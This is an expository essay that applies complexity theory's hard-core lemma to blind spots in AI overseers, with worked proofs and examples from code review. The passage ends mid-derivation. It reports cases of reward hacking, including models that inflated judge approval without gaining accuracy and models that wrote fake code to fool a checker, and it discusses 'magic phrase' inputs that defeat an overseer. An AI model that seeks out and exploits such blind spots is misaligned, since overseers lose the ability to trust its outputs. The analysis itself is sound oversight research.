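# Hard-core sets as a model for concentrated blind spots in an AI overseer

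## Average error, concentrated error and the problem for oversight

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person or model that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable. Developers train AI systems on these judgements and use them to decide which outputs to let through, so it matters how often an overseer is wrong and on which cases. An overseer that errs on 1% of cases might spread those errors across all the cases it judges, or make them all in one small region where its judgements are no more accurate than a coin toss.

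Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, has a precise notion of such a region, called a hard-core set. This is a set of cases on which every judge within some limit of ability, such as size or running time, does at most negligibly better than guessing. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that functions which are somewhat hard on average have such sets. The result is now called the hard-core lemma, and *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) lists uses for it in cryptography and in the design of learning algorithms. The lemma concerns Boolean functions and circuits, so applying it to AI overseers is an analogy, which could fail even though the theorem is true.

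The policy is the AI system whose outputs the overseer judges. A case is a task together with an output, and the base distribution is the mix of cases on which someone measured the overseer's accuracy. The error rate, written δ, is the share of that mix that the overseer judges wrongly. The overseer makes a false approval when it accepts a bad output and a false rejection when it rejects a good one. A blind spot is a region where the overseer's errors cluster.

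### Why approval stands in for the truth

Anthropic noted in a 2025 list of research directions that machine learning usually assumes a ground-truth signal for rewarding good outputs, and that this assumption works where people can reliably tell good outputs from bad. On tasks at the edge of human knowledge, they often can't. Experts disagree, make the same mistakes, or cost too much to consult in the numbers that training requires. Developers therefore use somebody's approval as a proxy for whether an output is good.

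The word "overseer" in this sense goes back to *Approval directed agents*, an essay by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano imagined an agent that estimates how highly a person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after long consideration, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to write down a goal for such an agent. The overseer's deliberation is hypothetical, so it can take hours and involve assistants or computers, even when the agent decides in a moment. Christiano expected failures to be mild, since a lazy overseer would produce a lazy agent and not a hostile one. But he also saw that the overseer might rate an action highly because they didn't understand it, and that an agent maximising approval might find and take that action. He hoped that an agent that also chose its internal steps of reasoning by approval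 would not look for such actions.

The overseer is now often a language model. Wang (2026) notes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that developers use AI judges to provide the reward where no hand-written checker exists. Wang trained small models on school mathematics, using as the reward the approval of judges that could not see the reference answers. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to held-out problems at the start and 91% after 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. The rise in approval without any rise in accuracy is evidence against the judge, but the model's failure to improve is only weak evidence, because the model gained nothing detectable from true rewards either.

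### Two overseers, each wrong 1% of the time

Two overseers can have the same error rate, δ = 1%, but make different kinds of errors. The noisy overseer reaches the right verdict on every case and then flips it with probability 0.01. The fixed overseer is always wrong on a particular set of cases that makes up 1% of the base distribution. An auditor who draws 10,000 cases at random from that distribution will find about 100 errors for each. To tell the overseers apart, the auditor has to give them the same cases again. The noisy overseer will correct 99% of its errors on the second try, while the fixed overseer will repeat all of its wrong answers.

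For training, the noisy overseer is nearly as good as a perfect one. A good output wins approval 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, so good outputs still come out far ahead. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, give the general formula. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the overseer accepts a bad output and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a good one, and let r be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. If errors depend on nothing except r, then

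expected approval = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r.

The factor in brackets, which they call J, is the gap in approval between good and bad outputs. For the noisy overseer, J is 0.98, so the signal is about 2% weaker than a perfect overseer's. Christiano made much the same observation in 2016, that an overseer that fails at random 1% of the time shifts the reward by only 0.01, so the learner still has a strong incentive to avoid seriously bad actions.

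The formula doesn't hold for the fixed overseer, because this overseer's errors depend on the case. J can still be 0.98 over the whole base distribution if half the outputs are bad and the errors are split evenly between good and bad outputs. But inside the blind spot J is −1, because the overseer approves every bad output there and rejects every good one.

The best experimental evidence that this matters comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two language models on decimal arithmetic using a checker with deliberate errors. Random errors, even at rates of 20% or 50%, slowed training but mostly left the final score unchanged. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and their real accuracy fell to almost nothing. The paper also compared a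 checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it gave worse results, so choosing between the two by error rate would have been a mistake.

Those errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a natural case, the short test suites (about three tests per task) that developers use to reward models for writing code. A suite that passes a wrong program once will pass it every time, so it is a fixed overseer in the sense above. Zhang found that about 48% of the 2,821 approvals that a stricter suite would have refused went to code with real bugs. But after 400 steps, models trained on the leaky tests scored only 0.2 percentage points below models trained on the stricter ones, and the share of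 false approvals had not grown. The models were small and the runs short, so a stronger policy might behave differently. Still, a fixed error does little harm while the policy stays about as likely to hit it as it was at the start.

### A reviewer who can read one component

Suppose an AI system, the policy, writes changes to a program, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. In 98% of changes, a single visible feature determines whether the change is safe, and the reviewer always judges these correctly. The other 2% are "interaction" changes, which affect two components, A and B, that exchange data. An interaction change is safe if it alters the data format of both components or neither, but it breaks the program if it alters only one. Each component's format changes half the time, independently of the other's, and the reviewer has time to read only one component before deciding.

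Here is how a reviewer fares who reads A and approves if A's format is unchanged. Each row accounts for 0.5% of all changes.

| A changed format | B changed format | The change is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | safe | approves, correctly |
| no | yes | unsafe | approves (false approval) |
| yes | no | unsafe | rejects, correctly |
| yes | yes | safe | rejects (false rejection) |

The reviewer is right on half of the interaction changes, so the average error is 0.02 × ½ = 1%, made up of 0.5% false approvals and 0.5% false rejections.

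Whatever the reviewer finds in A, B is equally likely to have changed or not, so the change is still exactly 50% likely to be safe. The same is true if the reviewer reads only B. Every reviewer who reads one component is therefore right half the time on these changes, whatever rule they use and however skilled or careful they are. The theory treats "all reviewers who read at most one component" as a class of overseers. A judge's edge on a region, written γ, is the amount by which their accuracy there exceeds one half, and everyone in this class has an edge of zero on the interaction changes.

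This reviewer is also a fixed overseer, because the errors always fall in the second and fourth rows. A colleague who reads A and approves only if the format *did* change would err in the first and third rows instead. So different reviewers make different mistakes, but all within the same 2%.

No reviewer in the class can avoid the 1% total error, but the split between false approvals and false rejections depends on the reviewer. One who approves a fraction p of interaction changes makes false approvals on p% of all changes and false rejections on (1 − p)%, so a reviewer who approves whenever in doubt turns the whole 1% into false approvals. AI judges lean roughly this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, though they also list exceptions. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge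 whether a computer-use agent has finished its task, accepting unfinished work accounted for two thirds of all errors and was the most common mistake of every judge tested. Assuming an even split is therefore fairly generous to the reviewer.

The reviewer's error rate depends on the mix of cases. If interaction changes make up a share q of what the policy submits, the error rate is q/2, which is 1% at the original share of 2% and 50% if the policy submits only interaction changes. The noisy overseer's error rate would stay at 1% for any mix.

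The numbers are illustrative and overstate how well real reviewers perform. In tests for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest AI code reviewers caught only about a third of known defects. Reviewers also fail for reasons other than missing information. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches. One of Anthropic's Haiku models accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It is not clear that more reading time would have prevented those 16 errors. The example leaves out such failures, which makes it easier to analyse but less realistic.

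### Failure by chance and failure on particular inputs

Christiano drew a closely related distinction in two posts of October 2016. He was looking for ways to build a capable agent out of many copies of a weaker one, where occasional failures accumulate. If a result depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, it will go wrong nearly 10% of the time. He used the term "reliability amplification" for reducing the chance of failure by combining several copies, for instance by letting three of them propose actions and vote. He assumed that a copy drawn at random is benign on all inputs with probability 1 − ε, and is as bad as an adversary could make it with probability ε. The chance of drawing a bad copy therefore doesn't depend on the question it is asked.

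Security amplification addresses inputs on which any copy of the agent is likely to fail. Christiano's examples include a "magic phrase" that makes the agent fail whenever it reads it, and an argument that is far more convincing than it should be. The aim is to make such inputs harder to find. His candidate method was meta-execution, in which no single copy looks at the whole input.

One measure of this second problem is prevalence, the probability that a random input is bad. Christiano thought it more meaningful to ask how difficult it is to find a bad input, because if that is exponentially hard, nobody will come across one in practice. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a reviewer approves any change whose comments contain a certain twenty-letter phrase. Fewer than one random twenty-letter string in 10²⁸ will match it, so the flaw's prevalence is almost zero, but anyone who has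 learned the phrase can type it. Prevalence does put a ceiling on difficulty, because if a share p of random cases are bad, a searcher who can recognise a bad case needs about 1/p tries to find one. In the code-review example, 0.5% of changes are unsafe and get approved anyway, so about 200 tries would be enough.

Christiano didn't think that difficulty reduces to a single number. The twenty-letter phrase helps show why, since an outsider has almost no chance of guessing it but whoever planted it already knows it. He also expected security amplification to work only on an agent that was fairly secure to begin with, and a reviewer who is at chance on 2% of ordinary cases may not be secure enough. He warned that the technique would not by itself protect an overseer from the agent it is training, so applying his distinction to a policy trained for approval goes further than he did.

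An overseer's 1% error rate leaves three questions open. The first is whether some region defeats a whole class of overseers. A single overseer always has a region that defeats it, because it is at chance on the cases it gets wrong combined with an equal share that it gets right. Together these take up 2% of the base distribution. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) poses the harder version for circuits, where a single set of that size would have to defeat all circuits up to a given size. The second question is whether a policy that learns only from the overseers' approval could find a region that defeats them all, if one exists. The third is whether it helps to repeat the judgement, with the same overseer or a different one, when the errors come from the case and not from bad luck.

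## What the hard-core lemma says and why it is true

It is easy to find a region where one overseer fails, but much harder to find one where every overseer in a class fails. For the code reviewer who approves if component A's format is unchanged, such a region consists of the reviewer's errors and an equal share of ordinary changes. But the colleague who approves only if A's format did change is right on every case in it, so the region depends on one reviewer's rule and not on a limit that the reviewers share. The hard-core lemma gives a condition under which there is another set of cases on which every overseer in the class fails, and one of its proofs gives a formula for choosing that set.

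### The easy case and the hard case

Let g(x) be 1 if the output in case x is good and 0 if it is bad. Judges try to predict g. A measure, written μ, gives each case a weight μ(x) between 0 and 1. Its density is the average weight over the base distribution. A judge's accuracy under a measure is the weight of the cases they judge correctly, divided by the total weight. An ordinary set of cases is a measure whose weights are all 0 or 1.

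Choose an error level δ and a small margin ε. In the form that *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* gives, the lemma guarantees that at least one of these holds:

- The easy case: some group of judges from the class, numbering on the order of log(1/δ)/ε², can be combined into a judge that is right on at least 1 − δ of the base distribution. The combined judge averages the group's verdicts and approves when the average passes a threshold.
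- The hard case: there is a measure of density at least 2δ under which no judge in the class is right more than 1/2 + ε of the time.

The class can be any collection of fixed rules that turn cases into verdicts, such as circuits of a given size or machine learning models of a given architecture, and the base distribution can be any distribution. If every such combination of judges errs on more than 1% of cases, then the easy case fails for δ = 1%, and there must be a measure with a density of at least 2% under which every judge in the class is nearly at chance. The lemma loses some strength because its condition is about combinations of many judges, while its conclusion is only about single judges.

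An easy case shows why there is nothing in between. If every judge in a class errs on 1% of cases, but each in a different place, then no region is hard for all of them. Most judges are right on any given case, so a vote among them corrects the errors. The lemma extends this observation to every class, including those whose errors overlap in complicated ways.

A density of 2δ is the best possible. If no judge does better than chance inside a region of density d, then even a judge who is right everywhere outside it errs on at least d/2 of all cases. So if the best judge errs on exactly δ, d can be at most 2δ.

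The converse of the lemma is that if a hard-core measure μ has density 2δ, every judge in the class errs on at least δ of all cases (ignoring ε). This is easier to prove than the lemma, and the proof in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* also makes hard-core measures more intuitive. The proof keeps the true label of each case x with probability μ(x) and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. No judge in the class can predict the new labels better than chance, because the measure is hard-core on the labels that remain and nobody can predict the coin tosses. Coin tosses replace a share 1 − 2δ of the labels, but half of them agree with the truth, so only 1/2 − δ of the labels change. A judge who was wrong on less than δ of the true labels would therefore be wrong on less than half of the new ones, which is impossible.

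Most discussions switch freely between measures and sets. To turn a measure into a set, include each case x independently with probability μ(x). If there are enough cases relative to the number of judges, the random selection makes little difference to any judge's accuracy, and some set produced this way has nearly the same density as the measure and is nearly as hard for every judge. Feldman (2009), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*, treats this step as well known.

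### Where the lemma comes from

Impagliazzo wanted to turn problems that are slightly hard on average into problems that are very hard on average. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) states his original version of the lemma. If every circuit of size S gets a Boolean function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then there is a set containing a fraction δ of the inputs on which every somewhat smaller circuit is right at most 1/2 + ε of the time.

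He used this to prove the XOR lemma, an earlier result of Andrew Yao. Suppose a small circuit receives k random inputs and must compute whether the function equals 1 on an odd or an even number of them. If at least one input lies in the hard-core set, the function's value on it is as unpredictable to the circuit as a coin toss, which makes the parity of the whole count equally unpredictable. The chance that all k inputs miss the set is (1 − δ)^k, so the circuit succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − δ)^k + ε. For δ = 1% and k = 500, (1 − δ)^k is about 0.7%, so a circuit that is right 99% of the time on single inputs is hardly better than guessing at the parity of 500. Bogdanov and Trevisan say that this argument may look "completely unsound", and then turn it into a short formal proof.

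Impagliazzo's set had density δ, and he asked whether 2δ was achievable. Thomas Holenstein showed in 2005 that it was. Feldman notes that Holenstein used the result to build a protocol for agreeing on a secret key from a much weaker protocol for agreeing on a single bit.

The lemma now has three families of proof. Impagliazzo's own argument assumes that for every large region there is a judge that does well on it, and combines those judges into one that does well overall. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio later recognised this as boosting, a standard machine learning technique for combining weak predictors into a strong one.

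The 1995 paper also contains a proof by Noam Nisan that treats the problem as a game. One player picks a judge, the other picks a measure of some fixed density, and the first player's payoff is the judge's accuracy under the measure. Both may randomise. If the second player has a strategy that keeps every judge's accuracy to at most 1/2 + ε, averaging the measures in that strategy gives a hard-core measure. If not, the min-max theorem implies that the first player has a random mix of judges with accuracy above 1/2 + ε on every measure of that density. This mix must do badly on only a few cases, because otherwise the second player could put all the weight on them. A modest sample of judges from the mix approximates it well enough to serve as the combined judge of the easy case.

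Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan introduced the third approach in 2009. They approximate the truth with a simple predictor that the judges cannot distinguish from it, then derive the hard-core measure from the predictor. The proof below uses this approach because it gives an explicit weight for each case.

### Building a predictor by successive correction

The predictor p assigns each case x an estimated probability p(x) that the output is good, starting at 1/2 for every case. Let c(x) = 1 if judge c approves case x and c(x) = −1 if c rejects it, and let E[...] be an average over the base distribution. Assume that the class contains a judge who approves everything and, for every judge, one who gives the opposite verdicts. The second assumption is mild, since a judge who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right.

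The gap g(x) − p(x) is positive on good outputs and negative on bad ones. If a judge tends to approve where the gap is positive and reject where it is negative, the judge's verdicts c(x) contain information that p lacks. The average E[c(x)·(g(x) − p(x))] measures how much they add.

We fix a small number τ and look for a judge in the class for whom this average exceeds τ. If there is one, we raise p(x) by τ wherever that judge approves and lower it by τ wherever they reject, then set any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. We repeat this until no judge in the class has an average above τ.

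To see that this process stops, follow the squared error E[(g − p)²]. After a correction, and before any resetting to 0 or 1, it becomes

E[(g − p − τc)²] = E[(g − p)²] − 2τ·E[c·(g − p)] + τ²·E[c²].

The judge's average exceeded τ, so the middle term takes away more than 2τ². Since c is always 1 or −1, the last term adds exactly τ². Each correction therefore reduces the squared error by more than τ². Resetting p to 0 or 1 can only reduce it further, because the truth is itself 0 or 1. The squared error starts at 1/4 and cannot fall below 0, so there are at most 1/(4τ²) corrections. Feldman gives the same argument on a scale from −1 to 1, starting from 0, as part of a boosting algorithm. The lemma requires only that a final p exists, so the proof holds even if finding a suitable judge at each step would take an enormous amount of computation.

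When the process stops, E[c·(g − p)] lies between −τ and τ for every judge in the class. (The lower limit comes from the judges with opposite verdicts.) Equivalently, up to the small error τ, the average of p over the cases any judge approves, weighted by how common those cases are, matches the share of them that are really good. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that researchers on algorithmic fairness had independently arrived at the same condition, which those researchers call multiaccuracy. They use it to require, for example, that predictions of loan repayment be right on average for each of many overlapping groups of people.

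### Weighting each case by the remaining gap

Now give each case the weight

μ(x) = |g(x) − p(x)|.

A case gets almost no weight if p is close to the truth, weight 1/2 if p is still at 1/2, and nearly full weight if p is confidently wrong. On a judge's scale of 1 and −1, the truth is 2g(x) − 1. Because g is either 0 or 1, |g − p|·(2g − 1) always equals g − p, and so for every judge in the class

E[μ·c·(2g − 1)] = E[c·(g − p)] ≤ τ.

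That inequality is the key step in the proof. The product c·(2g − 1) is 1 when the judge is right and −1 when they are wrong, so the left-hand side is the weight of the cases they get right minus the weight of those they get wrong. These two weights can differ by at most τ, so the judge's accuracy under the measure is at most 1/2 + τ/(2D), where D is the density of the measure.

We still need to show that D isn't tiny. Suppose someone approves each case x with probability p(x). Their chance of error on x is |g(x) − p(x)|, so their overall error rate is D. They would have the same error rate if they drew a single threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and approved every case where p(x) is at least that high. Since D is the average error rate over all thresholds, at least one threshold has an error rate of D or less. Applying that threshold to p gives a combination of judges from the class. If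 this combination errs on at most δ of cases, we have the easy case. Otherwise D is greater than δ, and setting τ = 2εδ makes every judge right at most 1/2 + ε of the time.

This proves the lemma with Impagliazzo's density of δ, using a combination of at most 1/(16ε²δ²) judges.

The argument doesn't require p to predict well. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that translates easily to oversight. Suppose an output is good if it meets at least two of three requirements. Each requirement is met half the time, independently of the others, and the judges can check the first two but not the third. Let p be the verdict that would be correct if the result for the third requirement were reversed.

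p is right when the first two requirements agree, since the third is then irrelevant, and wrong when they disagree. So p is right exactly half the time, and half the outputs it marks as good are bad. But no judge can improve on p through the correction process, because where p is wrong, the gap depends entirely on a requirement that the judges cannot check. The formula gives weight 1 to the outputs on which the first two requirements disagree and weight 0 to the rest, so the outputs with weight 1 form a hard-core set of density 1/2. The set is as large as it could be, since a judge who follows the first requirement errs on only a quarter of all outputs.

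### From δ to 2δ

The formula reached the best possible density in that example, but it can fall short by a factor of two. The loss is easiest to see on cases where p(x) = 1/2, which are the most uncertain but get a weight of only 1/2. Casacuberta and colleagues recover the missing density with two changes.

The first is to calibrate p, so that among the cases with p(x) = v, a share v really are good. The second is to scale up the weights:

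μ(x) = |g(x) − p(x)| / max(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

The divisor lies between 1/2 and 1, so dividing by it never lowers a weight and at most doubles it. Among the cases with p(x) = v, where v is at least 1/2, a share v of the outputs are good, and each gets weight (1 − v)/v. The remaining share, 1 − v, are bad, and each gets weight 1. The good and bad outputs therefore have the same total weight, 1 − v. When v is below 1/2, the roles of good and bad are reversed. For any v, the average weight of these cases is 2·min(v, 1 − v).

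A judge who approves whenever p(x) is at least 1/2 is wrong on the minority of cases at each value v of p, which is a share min(v, 1 − v). The density of the measure is therefore exactly twice this judge's error rate. Outside the easy case, the judge errs on more than δ of cases because it is a combination of judges from the class, so the density is at least 2δ.

Like the region that defeats a single overseer, the result consists of all of one judge's errors and an equal weight of that judge's correct verdicts. But the formula takes the correct verdicts from cases with the same value of p as the errors, and spreads the weight evenly over them. In the opening example, the correct verdicts came from ordinary changes, which other reviewers could also judge, so the colleague with the opposite rule had no trouble.

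After changing the weights, we must check again that every judge is at chance. The one-line identity still holds, but its right-hand side now contains the rescaled gap, (g − p)/max(p, 1 − p), so each correction must use a judge who correlates with this rescaled gap. Since the rescaling at most doubles the gap, each correction still reduces the squared error by a fixed amount if the steps are small enough. We can also calibrate p by replacing it on a group of cases with the true share of good outputs in that group. This also reduces the squared error, so we can alternate between the two kinds of step and the process still ends.

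Casacuberta and colleagues use this method to get a density as close to 2δ as one likes, with a combination of on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) judges. In their account, calibration produces the density, and the correction process keeps the judges at chance. The earlier proof by Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan used a stronger condition, that p be calibrated separately on each judge's approvals, and needed on the order of 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) judges. Both counts are larger than the log(1/δ)/ε² in the statement of the lemma. The classic proofs by Nisan and by Klivans and Servedio had a logarithmic dependence on δ but did not reach density 2δ.

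### A calculation with 100 outputs

Suppose the base distribution consists of 100 equally likely outputs, 90 of them good, and the correction process has ended with p = 0.9 for every output. This happens if the judges can tell that most outputs are good but not which ones. The predictor is calibrated, and the weights are as follows.

| Outputs | Number | Gap between g and p | Weight (gap ÷ 0.9) | Total weight |
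|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 90 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 10 |
| bad | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |

The total weight is 20, split evenly between good and bad outputs. Approving everything is right on 90% of the outputs but on only half of the weight. Its error rate δ is 10%, and the measure has density 20%, or 2δ. Without the division by 0.9, the total would have been 18. Keeping the 10 bad outputs and picking 10 of the good ones at random gives a set instead of a measure.

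A judge with some skill might reject 8 of the 10 bad outputs but also 9 of the 90 good ones. They are right on 89 of the 100 outputs, one fewer than someone who approves everything, so by ordinary accuracy they look slightly worse than useless. Under the weights, they are right on 8 from the bad outputs and 81/9 = 9 from the good ones, which is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The lemma still holds, because the process could not have stopped at p = 0.9 with such a judge in the class. Their verdicts have an average correlation of about 0.13 with the gap, so the process would have lowered p on the 17 outputs they reject, nearly half of which are bad, and the final measure would have been different.

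When p takes more than one value, calibration still splits the weight evenly between good and bad at each value. But the guarantee that no judge beats chance applies only to the measure as a whole. A judge could do better than chance on the outputs with p = 0.9 if it did worse than chance on those with p = 0.6, so that the two offset each other. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan rule this out with their stronger condition. They show that every Boolean function, hard or not, has a separate hard-core set within each sufficiently large group of a suitable partition, although the sets are small where the function is nearly constant.

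### The code reviewers again

The same process works on the code-review example, with all reviewers who read at most one component as the class. It starts with p = 1/2 everywhere. Two of the reviewers read A and apply opposite rules to interaction changes. Both are always right on the ordinary changes and at chance on the rest, so each reviewer's verdicts have a correlation of 0.98 × 1/2 = 0.49 with the gap. The process corrects p alternately towards each of them. These corrections add up on the ordinary changes, where the two reviewers agree, and cancel on the interaction changes, where they always disagree. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the step size τ is 0.001, and after about 500 corrections p is within roughly 0.001 of the truth on the ordinary changes. The general bound allows up to 250,000 corrections. Calibration closes the remaining distance, and p stays at 1/2 on the interaction changes.

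At that point no reviewer in the class can improve p. The ordinary changes have no gap left, and on the interaction changes every reviewer is right exactly half the time, so their verdicts have zero correlation with the gap.

The unscaled formula gives weight 0 to ordinary changes and 1/2 to interaction changes, for a density of 1%. For interaction changes, max(p, 1 − p) = 1/2, so dividing by it raises their weight to 1 and the density to 2%. The hard-core measure is therefore the set of interaction changes, with ε = 0, and its density is twice the reviewers' error rate of 1%.

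For δ = 1%, the easy case of the lemma also holds here. Both cases can hold at once, and a combination that includes one reviewer of A and one reviewer of B can read both components.

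## What the lemma does and does not show about an overseer

The lemma is about how accurately circuits of limited size can compute a yes-or-no function. This corresponds fairly well to how accurately judges of limited ability can tell good outputs from bad ones, but each part of the correspondence rests on an assumption that may fail for real overseers.

| In the lemma | In oversight | What may not carry over |
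|---|---|---|
| the function's value on an input | whether the output in a case is good | experts may disagree, or the output may be partly good |
| the distribution of inputs | the base distribution | training changes which outputs the policy submits |
| all circuits of size s | all overseers within some limit of ability | an overseer's ability has no obvious unit |
| every circuit errs on at least δ | every overseer errs on at least δ | developers measure a few overseers and not the whole class |
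| the hard-core set | a blind spot that the whole class shares | people may have no way to recognise it |

### The objection that the conclusion is trivial

Suppose a developer finds that an overseer errs on 1% of cases, applies the lemma, and concludes that the overseer is at chance on a set containing 2% of cases. The conclusion is true, but the developer didn't need the lemma to reach it, because any overseer's errors combined with an equal number of its correct verdicts form such a set. The same construction works for a medical test or a weather forecaster, and it adds no information beyond the error rate.

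The lemma is stronger than the trivial version, in which someone picks the region after seeing the overseer's verdicts. In the lemma, the region is fixed first, and no overseer in the class does much better than chance on it. Luca Trevisan called the theorem "one of the bits of magic of complexity theory", as quoted in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024).

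The difference matters to a developer who replaces the overseer. A new overseer may do very well on a region built from the old one's mistakes. If both err on 1% of cases and their errors are independent, the new overseer will be right on about 99% of that region. On a hard-core set, any replacement from the same class is right at most 1/2 + ε of the time. The lemma limits each overseer's accuracy only over the whole set, so a replacement can catch a particular bad output that the old overseer approved, but it will make new mistakes elsewhere in the set.

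### What a measured error rate can establish

This reply works only if every overseer in the class errs on at least δ of cases, and measuring one overseer doesn't show that. If one overseer errs on 1% of cases, the best overseer in its class errs on *at most* 1%, but the lemma applies with δ = 1% only if the best one errs on *at least* 1%. Another overseer in the class, perhaps the same model with a better prompt, might err on only 0.1%.

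The measurement puts an upper limit on the size of the shared region. Every overseer in the class errs on about half of such a region, so if an overseer's error rate is 1%, the region can be at most 2% of the base distribution, or 2.5% if ε is 0.1. But the measurement gives no lower limit, and there may be no shared region at all.

Even the ceiling depends on where the correct answers come from. Suppose the person auditing a code reviewer also reads only component A and labels each change by the reviewer's rule. The auditor will find no errors, although the reviewer is wrong on 1% of changes. The labels have to come from outside the class, for instance from running the changed program.

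The lemma's condition also covers combinations of overseers, and Casacuberta and colleagues allow a combination to apply further logic to its members' verdicts. For δ = 1% and ε = 0.1, the count log(1/δ)/ε² is about 460, so a combination can have several hundred members.

In *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011) asked how much of this is avoidable. All the proofs they knew of assumed that the function is hard even for a class able to take a majority vote over at least about 1/ε verdicts. They showed that a broad type of proof, which uses the judges only as black boxes, cannot establish the lemma for some classes of circuit too weak to take such votes. Proofs of this type must also assume hardness against combinations that receive advice, in an amount that grows with 1/ε and with the logarithm of the number of judges. The advice can depend on the correct answers, and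 could, for example, name the judges to consult. In oversight terms, the condition has to hold even for a panel picked by someone who already knew the answers, so a developer who tries a few panels and sees no improvement has tested much less than the condition requires.

The code reviewers fail this condition, since a reviewer of A and a reviewer of B together can avoid all errors. They still have a shared region, because it follows directly from what each reviewer can read. The lemma's condition is therefore sufficient for a shared region but not necessary. When an overseer clearly lacks some piece of information, a direct argument may be more useful than the lemma.

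### What better evidence would look like

A stall would be better evidence. In a stall, many varied judges, and the best combinations anyone can build from them, all stop improving at the same error rate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something close to this among nine language models. On a task with two possible answers, the best model was right on 91.2% of items and a majority vote of all nine on 88.7%, and two methods of weighting the votes helped little. If no weighted vote of the nine could beat 91.2%, the lemma would imply that they share a region of about 17.6% of the items.

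That conclusion would cover only those nine models. A developer with enough labelled cases can test the combinations of a short list of existing judges, but the result doesn't cover next year's model. A conclusion about every judge that runs in under a minute would be far more useful, but nobody can test them all. Complexity theorists have much the same problem. Proving that no circuit of a given size can compute some function appears to be far out of reach, according to Lu and colleagues, so theorists usually assume such limits exist.

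A stall can also have causes other than the judges' limits. *STRIVE* (2026) compared 11 configurations of AI judges with human answers on 30 items. All 11 missed the same five items, and majority votes did worse than the best single judge. The paper attributes this ceiling to ambiguity in the items. If that is right, a more capable judge might do no better. Kohli's correct answers were also the majority view of 100 annotators, although the annotators' disagreement explained only a minor part of how far the panel fell short of nine independent judges. Models trained on similar data may also share mistakes that a differently trained model of the same size would avoid.

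The boosting proof can be adapted into a more demanding test. The tester mixes the cases that the current panel gets wrong with an equal weight of cases it gets right, then searches the class for a judge that beats chance on the mixture. If there is one, the tester adds it to the panel and repeats the process. If the search fails, the last mixture is a candidate for the shared region. Blanc and colleagues note that all known proofs of the lemma fit this pattern and limit the weight of any single case, so that the mixture can't shrink to a handful of examples.

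A failed search may still mean only that there was too little data. The same paper constructs a class for which m labelled cases are enough to find a judge with an edge of γ, but roughly m/γ² are needed to learn to be right 99% of the time. For an edge of 0.1, that is 100 times as many.

### The loss of size

The usual measure of a circuit's ability is its size, the number of logic gates. If every circuit of size s errs on at least 1% of inputs, the lemma gives a region but guarantees its hardness only against circuits of size about γ²s. On that region, the accuracy of these smaller circuits can exceed 50% by at most γ. For γ = 0.1, which allows 60% accuracy, their size is s/100, up to constant factors. Vinayak Kumar's *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* gives the best known bound as γ²s/log(1/δ), which for δ = 1% is closer to s/460. Holenstein's region of density 2δ comes with a larger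 loss in circuit size, which grows with the length of the input.

The lemma's guarantee covers only judges smaller than s because the proof combines judges. Suppose that on every large region some judge of size s′ had an edge of γ. A vote among roughly 1/γ² such judges could then be right on 99% of all cases, much as it takes about 1/γ² tosses to tell a coin with bias γ from a fair one. That vote would have size of about s′/γ². So if no judge of size s is right on 99% of cases, there must be a large region where no judge of size about γ²s has an edge of γ, though a larger judge might.

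Suppose reading time stands in for size. If every reviewer with 100 minutes per change errs on at least 1% of changes, we can infer that there is a region where every reviewer with about one minute fails. Some reviewer with 100 minutes might still do well there. The reply to the triviality objection therefore needs a large qualification, because to be sure that an equally strong replacement won't help, a developer would need to know that overseers at least a hundred times stronger also err on 1% of cases.

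Lu and colleagues had shown that proofs that work by combining the judges' verdicts cannot avoid this loss, but a different kind of proof might have avoided it. Blanc and colleagues ruled that out by giving a function for which the stronger statement is false. They start from the majority function, which is easy to restate in terms of oversight. Suppose that an output is good if it meets more than half of k requirements, and that each requirement is met half the time, independently of the others. An overseer's ability is the number of requirements they can check.

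An overseer who checks half of the requirements does best to go with the majority of what they see. They are wrong when the unchecked half leans the other way by a larger margin. Its margin is larger about half the time, and it leans the other way in half of those cases, so the error rate is about 1/4. For example, an overseer who checks 50 of 101 requirements errs on about 25% of outputs.

Now consider overseers who check one requirement and approve if the output meets it. Write xᵢ = 1 if the output meets requirement i and xᵢ = −1 if it doesn't. The overseer who checks requirement i is right when xᵢ has the same sign as the sum of all the x's. On any region, the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, averaged over the k possible choices of requirement, is therefore

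(1/k) · E[ |x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ| ],

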